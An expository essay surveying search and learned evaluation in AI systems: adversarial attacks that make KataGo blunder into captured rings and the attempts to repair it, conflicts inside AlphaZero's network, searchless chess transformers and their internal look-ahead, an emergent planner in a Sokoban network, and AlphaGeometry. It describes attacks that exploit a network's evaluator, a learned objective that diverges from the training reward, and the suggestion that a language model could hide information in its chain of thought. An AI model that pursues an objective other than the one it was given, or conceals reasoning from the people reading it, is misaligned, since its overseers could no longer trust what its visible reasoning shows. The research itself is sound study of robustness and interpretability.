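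Averaging causes part of the problem. In the most unforgiving version with two moves available at each turn, one move from the current position wins and the other loses. The difference between the two branches' shares of winning positions therefore starts at 100 percentage points, but it halves with each further move and is about 0.1 points ten moves down. A search that spreads its visits evenly over those depths can't tell the branches apart, even with an evaluator that is never wrong.

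Real chess has many unforgiving positions. Using Stockfish as the judge, Nguyen and Ramanujan found that in 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. But they did not show that search harms play in chess, and chess programs have gained a great deal from searching deeper. Search pathology is therefore a poor first guess when a strong program blunders. The evidence from KataGo also counts against it, because more search made KataGo harder to beat.

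### The ring that KataGo could not see

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called the adversary, to exploit KataGo. Their method closely resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

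The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. So Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. They then increased how much KataGo could search.

In the first successful attack, the adversary secured a corner, left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the stray stones meant that KataGo got no points for that territory, so the adversary won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Human players would regard the stray stones as dead and give KataGo the win, but KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules and was set to use them. Wang and colleagues then added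 a few lines of code to stop KataGo passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

They then trained a new adversary against this patched version. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary placed a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones formed a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

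Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version playing with 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond human strength. The adversary itself plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it.

Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo much more search. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million, a setting at which a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. They played only 50 games at each setting, so the true figure for ten million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, as Gwern's argument predicts, but the improvement was slow. At ten million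 visits, KataGo had about 2,400 times as much search as in the 4,096-visit games and still lost most of the time to an opponent using 600 visits.

The long delay before the capture helps explain why search can fail to correct the evaluator. The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game from a later version of the attack in which KataGo made the fatal move at move 198 and lost the ring at move 233. If the evaluator misjudges the ring until just before the capture, the search has to follow about 35 moves of accurate play to reach a correct estimate, because shorter lines all end in positions that the evaluator still misjudges.

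Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would normally make the game hopeless. Other players have since used ring attacks against two more strong Go programs, FineArt and Sai.

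Wang and colleagues found traces of the fault in the network's internal activity. They compared a position containing a ring with the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The activity was similar for both positions up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Later training against ring positions changed activity in those channels.

### Attempts to repair it

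KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The networks soon learned to beat the original adversary. In one test, the adversary lost all 50 games against a 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring, taking 47% of games against a network that used 4,096 visits.

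*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, tested this defence on later networks and added two new defences. The table gives the main results, including those of Wang and colleagues.

| Version attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring | 97% at 4,096; 82% at 1 million; 72% at 10 million |
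| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | retrained ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | "gift" | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | two newly trained rings | 81% and 91.5% at 512; 4% and 5% at 4,096 |
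| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring from the final round | 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer network | original ring | 2.5% at 512 |
| Transformer network | retrained ring | 78% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a place where it would then need to capture one back. A standard rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo's simulator included the rule, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves it forbids. More search does help against this attack. Pelrine could carry it out against KataGo at one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

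In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and KataGo in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a new version of the attack each time. KataGo learned to beat nearly every attacker it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time. Then they trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* also describes another new attacker, which begins by passing several times and won 91.5% of games at 512 visits. Both almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, so training and search together nearly defeated these two attacks. But the attacker from the final round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

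Humans see much the same problem in all these rings, and a novice can learn to defend against them. The network apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

One suspected cause of the blunders was the convolutional network that KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used. Convolutional networks analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test would fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. According to the project page *Vision transformer*, this program won two of three games against professionals, but lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, and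 78% to a version that had.

Convolution is therefore not the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that only plays its equal, with the same blind spots, has little reason to build rings or attack them, so its evaluator gets hardly any practice at judging them. If they are right, the fault comes from the procedure that made AlphaZero strong. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or generating attacks with less computing power, since the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side in their nine rounds. They also found, encouragingly, that defending against any single fixed attack is quick and easy, a finding repeated on the project's overview page, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

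The defence study, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, seems to be the latest direct test. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still cites the original attack as its example of a weakness in a leading Go program. It contrasts the attack, which took a lot of compute to train, with MADRID, a method that searches for situations a program plays badly and doesn't need to train an opponent. A search of that kind takes less compute and might supply the variety of attacks that the nine rounds lacked, though nobody appears to have tried it on KataGo. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work against current networks.

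### Two outputs that disagree

Turner worried that the evaluator might track something other than winning. Search also has no single assessment to correct, because the network's proposer and evaluator can conflict. Grupen and colleagues found such conflicts in many positions when they studied AlphaZero in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). For instance, the proposer might give a high probability to a move that leads to a position the evaluator scores below the alternatives. They also found that the evaluator could be inconsistent and generalise poorly even where the proposer played perfectly.

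Grupen and colleagues trace this to how AlphaZero explores during training, and to a tension in its objective between choosing moves accurately and estimating values accurately. If the program plays well, it mostly visits positions that good play leads to, so the evaluator gets little training on others. In the best cases, their modified training method reduced the contradictions by 76% and the evaluator's average error by 55%. The repair may not make a program stronger, since Martin and Sandholm suggest that good play may not need such agreement.

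If the evaluator rates a position as lost but the proposer favors a move that leads directly to it, neither of the network's outputs can be taken alone as the program's goal. The program's play depends on how the search combines them and on how long the search runs.

### A mistaken estimate or a different goal

Gwern doubts that the KataGo attacks are relevant to the dispute, because programs that don't plan tend to be even easier to exploit. The results support that comparison, since KataGo did worst with no search. But Turner's claim was about where AlphaZero's decisions come from, and on that point the attacks are evidence for his view. In the ring positions, the evaluator's error usually determined KataGo's moves at every search budget that was practical to test.

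KataGo's blunders look more like the result of a false belief about who is winning than of a rival goal. Its evaluator gave a chance of winning above 99% in a lost position, and the estimate collapsed once the capture was close. But an evaluator that had learned to value big connected groups for their own sake might produce many of the same moves, and the games alone can't rule that out.

KataGo's written goal was correct throughout. The simulator scored all of these games properly under the rules KataGo had trained with. People who tried to repair the program changed its practice positions, its opponents and the type of network, but apart from a stopgap rule about passing, they didn't need to change its definition of a win. Someone who had read that definition before 2022 would have fully understood KataGo's goal but had no warning that the program would let an amateur capture a ring of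 its stones.

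## Chess networks that play without a search program

AlphaGo Zero's network played strongly even with its search switched off, and researchers have since trained chess networks that never had a search program to guide. The argument for hybrids assumes instead that a network only guides a search, and that the search program, with its written goal, makes the choice.

### A network that learned from Stockfish

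In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish 16's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move in a position. The positions came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish had a twentieth of a second for each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

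To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through the opponent's replies. The network can't simply have memorised the answers, since nearly every game soon reaches a new position. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles in the main test began from a position in the training data.

On Lichess the program earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the two pools of players aren't comparable, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost games that a program would play on. A separate tournament between programs gave these results:

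| Program | Search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, proposer only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, evaluator only | none | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Lc0, proposer only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Lc0, evaluator only | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Lc0 | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
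| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but it was 412 Elo points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. The Elo formula predicts that it would score about 9% against Stockfish. Lc0 was 440 points stronger with search than with its evaluator alone. These comparisons are rough, because the programs were trained differently and most of them could use the history of the game.

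Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, designed a network to play strongly rather than to imitate Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design beat theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another searchless network, which learned from Stockfish 17.

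### Computing an answer and recalling one

A network that has learned to predict the results of a search doesn't necessarily search. Beren Millidge's forum essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* separates two ways of arriving at an answer. A direct optimiser works out its answer to each new situation on the spot, as tree search does. If $U(s,a)$ measures how good action $a$ is in situation $s$, a direct optimiser looks for

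$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

An amortised optimiser does most of the work beforehand. Training adjusts the weights $\phi$ of a network $f_\phi$ to fit many situations $s_i$ for which somebody already has good answers $a_i$:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \text{loss}\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The network can then respond to a new situation in a single pass. Amortising computation means spreading it over many uses, and here most of the computation goes into producing the training data.

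Facing seven counters in the counter game, a direct player would work through the possible lines of play and find that taking three counters wins, while an amortised player would have learned that answer from solved examples. Nobody could tell them apart by watching ordinary games, but only the direct player would adapt at once to a new rule for winning or benefit from extra thinking time.

AlphaZero combines the two kinds, because its direct search starts from amortised predictions. Millidge thinks mostly amortised agents are probably safer, since their behaviour tends to stay close to their training data, whereas a direct optimiser with enough computing power can do something completely new. People can also control a direct optimiser by editing its objective, but with an amortised one they have to rely on their choice of rewards and training data.

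An amortised network might also contain a direct optimiser, since running a search is sometimes the best way to predict its result. Researchers have to look inside the network to check whether it contains one.

### Future moves inside Lc0

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Lc0's proposer with no search program running. The network is a 15-layer transformer that handles each of the 64 squares as a separate item, so researchers can study its internal activity one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count this sequence as three moves.

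For each puzzle they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the changed position. The replacement had an unusually large effect at the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example). In layer 10, the average effect there was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the square of the first move and the changed square, was on average equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

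Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries this information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They deleted only the number that controls this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to cut a probability of 50% to below 18%. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from a network's activity. It identified the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

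This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and that its choice depends on the representation. It is much weaker evidence of search, which involves comparing several lines. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network makes such comparisons, and they picked puzzles where look-ahead was likely.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves too, although the seventh was faint. Cruz also studied 609 positions in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Tampering with the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it seems to compare alternatives. But the components involved varied with the pattern of squares and with whether checkmate was near, which would fit a collection of specialised tricks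 as well as a general search. Cruz concedes that the results can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The network can find the winning move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out for each layer which move the same network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were much the same as in puzzles the network solved. In 97% of cases, the network's own evaluator gave a higher score to the position after the right move.

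The late layers apparently shift the network's choice toward safe moves, while most of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved. They also ran the kind of search that produces Lc0's training targets, and on average 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move. So the training targets for these positions would have favoured the winning move, but the network had learned a tendency toward caution that outweighed this. With enough search, the full Lc0 program does play the winning move.

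### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The best evidence of an actual search procedure comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network in these studies is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers three times per move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learned from reward alone, with no search program or simulator to use when choosing a move.

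Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Using probes, they could predict for each square whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Altering the plans inside the network changed what it did.

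Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the network's plans reach about 50 steps ahead. They also found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box. Extra computation improves its results, as one would expect of a direct optimiser.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the procedure to particular weights. Some parts of the network's memory, called path channels, store the direction in which a box or the player will leave each square. One group of weights extends a route a square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Erasing the contents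 of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, had the same structures.

This counts as a search procedure because the network builds candidate routes, discards some and chooses among the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, the term Hubinger and colleagues use for a trained network that runs its own search. They also found that its learned objective differs from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activity in the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The network tends to take the shorter of two routes only because that one usually connects to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. This unintended mismatch is harmless. The label is debatable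 because Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent its objective explicitly, and here the preference for short routes is a side effect of how routes grow.

### Does training favour an inner search?

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may produce models that search, both because search helps in varied tasks and because training tends to favour compact solutions. A search procedure and an objective take less space to describe than a separate response for every situation.

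In his 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov replies that a short program can need a great deal of computation. The shortest sorting program, for example, probably shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, adjusts a computation of fixed size, and a search would use up steps that the network could use for better heuristics. Vendrov therefore expects inner search to be rare, except in tasks such as random mazes that offer few shortcuts.

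John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, objected to Vendrov's definition of "search" as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He uses the word for any general process that takes in a goal and returns a plan. People mostly do this by breaking a problem into smaller ones, without listing candidates. The smaller problems are themselves search problems, so one general procedure can handle them all, which is why he thinks training would favour it.

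*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a position between these two. It compares a network to a grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on instincts shaped by years of calculation. It predicts that such networks contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, and that even maze-solving networks won't apply one procedure over and over.

So far the evidence fits Vendrov's exception quite well. Sokoban levels resemble random mazes, and a recurrent network can repeat a step without storing a copy of it in every layer. The Sokoban network applies one procedure repeatedly, although *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warned that recurrence would change its argument. Lc0's network runs through its 15 layers only once, and what researchers have found there looks more like the grandmaster's instincts. Wentworth's definition is harder to satisfy. The Sokoban network can plan for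 targets in new places, but nobody has shown it can take in a different kind of goal.

### Search in a language model's own text

Language models can get around the limit on layers by writing out intermediate steps. A model runs through its layers once for each small piece of text, and each run can use what the model has already written. This lets it propose a step, check it and go back. Sandmann and colleagues describe this as a search over possible chains of thought, with the language model as the proposer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on chains that succeeded, much as AlphaZero's proposer learns to copy the search it guides. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's revised plans with the self-corrections of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025.

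People can read this kind of search, but they may not find a goal in it. The model's weights determine which ideas it tries and when it stops, unless somebody attaches an outside checker such as Lean. The text may also be an incomplete record. Millidge suggests that a model might encode extra information in its words to use later.

### Playing on without a written goal

Without its search program, Lc0 still plays strongly, with a Lichess rating above 2600, but it no longer checks any line of play for checkmate. The rule for winning affected its weights during training but is not used to choose moves afterwards. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is further removed from the rule because it learned from Stockfish's estimates rather than the results of games.

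This causes trouble in positions that are already won. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it would take. Several moves can therefore have almost the same score, and the program may switch between winning plans and occasionally draw or even lose. They fixed this by using Stockfish during play. If the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed it, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

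Their program still has one readable instruction, which is to play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. A programmer could change "highest" to "lowest" and probably get a program that gives its pieces away. But the instruction depends on a learned prediction, so it is only as reliable as the network. A program that plays the move its proposer ranks highest, as Lc0 does without search, has no instruction about winning.

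Anyone who relies on a written goal for safety therefore has to keep the search program and make sure it has enough influence on the system's choices. Chess programmers have a good reason to keep it, since search still adds hundreds of Elo points. In Atari games, MuZero gained little from search, so programmers could drop it to save computing time.

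## AlphaGeometry: a symbolic prover with learned suggestions

AlphaGeometry's network is a small language model that suggests points to add to a diagram. A second program writes the proof and checks whether it has reached the goal. The network's role is much narrower than that of Lc0's network, which can play a whole game of chess with its search program switched off. Trinh, Wu and colleagues built AlphaGeometry and tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as they report in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024).

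### One short theorem

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the method with a triangle ABC in which sides AB and AC are equal. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. First, the symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies fixed rules of the form "if X, then Y", adding each new fact to a list, until it derives the goal or has nothing left to add. In this example, it runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal.

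The language model then takes in the problem and proposes an extra point, D, the midpoint of BC. The engine runs again with two more facts, that BD equals DC and that D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they have three pairs of equal sides. They are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal. The goal is now on the engine's list, so the program stops. If the engine had stalled again, the model would have suggested another point. A hard problem from the 2015 olympiad took three extra points.

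The engine also solves equations between angles, lengths and ratios. Suppose it has derived $a - b = b - c$ and $d - c = a - d$. Both $b$ and $d$ are then halfway between $a$ and $c$, so $b = d$. The engine finds such consequences by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations.

AlphaGeometry's explicit goal is the statement to prove, which a person supplies with each problem. Its model receives the goal as part of its input, so it doesn't need retraining when a user asks for a proof of a different statement, as long as the system's language can express it. AlphaZero's evaluator would need retraining for a new goal, because it learned to predict success at one fixed goal.

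### What a bad suggestion costs

If the model had proposed the midpoint of AB instead, the engine would have used one run to derive some true facts about that midpoint, failed to reach the goal, and moved on to another suggestion.

A badly chosen point could not have led to a false proof if the engine is sound, meaning that its rules derive only true statements from true ones. Adding a point assumes nothing new about the original triangle, as long as such a point exists. A misjudgement by AlphaGeometry's model wastes time or leaves a problem unsolved, whereas KataGo lost the game because it misjudged a ring of stones.

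Soundness depends on correct code, however. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 olympiad problem. The error came from the symbolic part, which is supposed to be the trustworthy one. One step relies on three points lying on a line, which the proof never establishes. The researchers suspect an implementation mistake.

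### Learning from invented theorems

Few geometry proofs written by humans exist in a form that a program can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and ran the engine on each to derive everything it could. For every derived fact, the program traced back through the proof to find the smallest set of conditions needed to prove that fact.

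Some of those conditions concern points that the theorem doesn't mention. In one example, the engine proved that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, using two points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw HA or BC. The program moved D and E from the problem into the proof, where they became extra constructions for the model to learn. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs contained at least one such construction. None of the olympiad problems in their test was among the 100 million theorems.

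They trained the model from scratch to predict the text of all these proofs, then trained it further on the 9 million. It has 151 million weights, which is very small for a language model. It learned to imitate the constructions in proofs that already worked and got no reward for solving problems, whereas AlphaZero's network learned from the results of games.

### Ranking the suggestions

AlphaGeometry uses beam search to find sequences of constructions. In each of up to 16 rounds, it samples 32 continuations of every partial sequence it has kept, then keeps up to 512 of the best.

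"Best" here means most probable according to the language model. If the model gives one construction a probability of 0.4 and the next 0.1, the pair scores 0.04. A pair with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 scores 0.06 and ranks higher, even if the first pair would leave the engine one step from a proof. Trinh and colleagues call this score a "value function", but it measures how probable a sequence is. AlphaGeometry has no learned evaluator like AlphaZero's to estimate how close it is to a proof.

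TongGeometry, a rival system, does have a learned evaluator. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to propose constructions and another to estimate how many steps remained. With the proposer alone, TongGeometry solved 28 of AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems. Adding the evaluator let it solve the other two, which were the hardest in the set. On a broader set of 225 problems, the evaluator raised the score from 177 to 183, so it helps, but most of the benefit of learning here comes from the proposer.

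### The 2024 result

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems, or 24 if the faulty proof doesn't count. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 and an average silver medallist 22.9, by the researchers' rough conversion of contest scores. The engine alone solved 14. With GPT-4 suggesting the extra points it solved 15, and with 18 hand-written rules for adding points it solved 18. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs without an engine.

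Judging by these comparisons, the trained model seems to account for 11 of the 25 problems the system solved. But the system lost surprisingly little when Trinh and colleagues cut back its training or its search. It still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the training data, and the same number when the search either kept only 8 sequences instead of 512 or stopped after two rounds instead of 16. It also solved 21 without the first stage of training, on all 100 million proofs. Most of those proofs were pure deductions by the engine, so the model apparently suggests better points when it has learned what the engine can do without help.

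### AlphaGeometry 2 and the limits of its language

AlphaGeometry can attempt only problems that can be stated in its specialised language. The original language had nine kinds of statement, such as "these two lengths are equal" or "these four points lie on a circle", and could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It could not express problems about finding the size of an unknown angle, or about what happens as a point moves along a line.

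*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended language that covers 88%. It still can't express inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations or problems with an arbitrary number of points. People had to translate problems by hand for the original system, but Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, could translate 33 of the 44 problems that the new language can express.

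They rewrote the engine too, making it over 300 times faster and able to handle two names for the same point. To prove that lines $a$ and $b$ meet on a circle, for instance, the engine can take a point where $a$ crosses the circle, show that this point also lies on $b$, and conclude that the lines meet there. The new language models are based on Gemini and were trained on about 300 million theorems. Before suggesting a point, a model now receives a list of what the engine has already derived and what it could derive if the goal were true. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

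AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a set that covers all the IMO geometry from those 25 years. The original solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. Much of the gain over the original comes from a language that can state more problems. The original could state only 33 of the 50, so at least nine of the 15 extra solutions are to problems it could not have attempted.

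The new engine solved 16 problems without any suggestions, which leaves 26 that needed extra points. The model's first guesses are mostly poor. Its most probable suggestion alone solved two of the 26, and sampling 32 suggestions without a tree search solved nine. But even crude suggestions help a lot when an engine can test many of them quickly. A model trained for only 250 steps, combined with the engine and a single tree search, solved 27 of the 50.

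*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad within 30 seconds, and that its combined score with AlphaProof was one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 handled this problem instead of AlphaProof because Lean's library lacked much of the geometry needed to state such questions, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

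### How far symbolic methods go alone

An older approach avoids extra points altogether. Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. For the triangle with two equal sides, put B at $(-1, 0)$, C at $(1, 0)$ and A at $(x, y)$. The condition that AB equals AC simplifies to $4x = 0$. The claim that the angles at B and C are equal becomes $y(1+x) = y(1-x)$, or $2xy = 0$. The second expression is a multiple of the first:

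$$2xy = \frac{y}{2} \cdot 4x$$

The claim therefore holds whenever the condition does, leaving aside degenerate cases, and no midpoint was needed.

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 15 with it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, although they could not express four of the 30 in their software. They used a laptop, and 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine solved 21 problems without a neural network. But the method produces long algebra from which a human reader learns little, and it runs out of memory on some problems.

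Duan and colleagues still added points, but chose them at random instead of using a language model. Their program made up to 4,096 attempts at each problem, rerunning the engine with new points each time, and solved 25 of the 30. They then had it favour points that looked special in the drawing, such as a place where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. This version, called HAGeo, solved 28 without a neural network.

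| System | Source of extra points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | none | 14 |
| Wu's method | none | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with Wu's method | none | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | trained language model | 25 (24 without the faulty proof) |
| Duan and colleagues' engine | random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | simple heuristics | 28 |
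| TongGeometry | trained proposer | 28 |
| TongGeometry | trained proposer and evaluator | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | several trained language models | 30 |

HAGeo's random version had a better engine as well as different suggestions. Its engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's original and can handle two names for one point, so the result doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model is no better than chance. Nobody seems to have tested random points and the trained model on the same engine. But the result weakens the claim that the model accounts for 11 of the solved problems, since a faster engine and thousands of random attempts can achieve about as much.

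The 30 problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings. HAGeo solved 70% of them with 8,192 attempts per problem, the random version solved 53%, and AlphaGeometry solved 43% with a smaller search than in its original test. On the hardest group, HAGeo solved two problems, while the random version and AlphaGeometry solved none.

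### Agents built on language models

The newest systems give the language model more to do. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, which uses a language model with 32 billion weights that reasons in ordinary language. At each step the model proposes either a new point or an intermediate statement for the engine to prove, and it sees the result before its next step. InternGeometry can take 200 steps in one attempt and makes up to 256 attempts at each problem.

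InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, which appears to be the highest published score on that set. Seed-Geometry, a redesign of TongGeometry presented in *Seed-Prover* (2025), solved 43. InternGeometry solved two problems that AlphaGeometry 2 didn't, from 2018 and 2023, for which people normally use advanced techniques that AlphaGeometry 2's engine lacks. InternGeometry's engine includes some extra theorems, so the improvement isn't due to the agent alone.

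The ablations do show that its language model matters. The system solved 22 problems after the model's initial training on worked examples, and 44 after reinforcement learning in which a step was rewarded only if it worked and the whole proof succeeded. It solved 35 when the model could add points but not propose intermediate statements. Zhao and colleagues stress that they used only 13,000 training examples, compared with AlphaGeometry 2's 300 million, but their model had already learned a lot of mathematics from earlier training.

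A general-purpose model isn't necessarily a good proposer. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that prompting commercial models for extra points brought only modest gains, while a model with 7 billion weights, further trained on 100,000 invented problems, helped its engine solve 22 of the 30.

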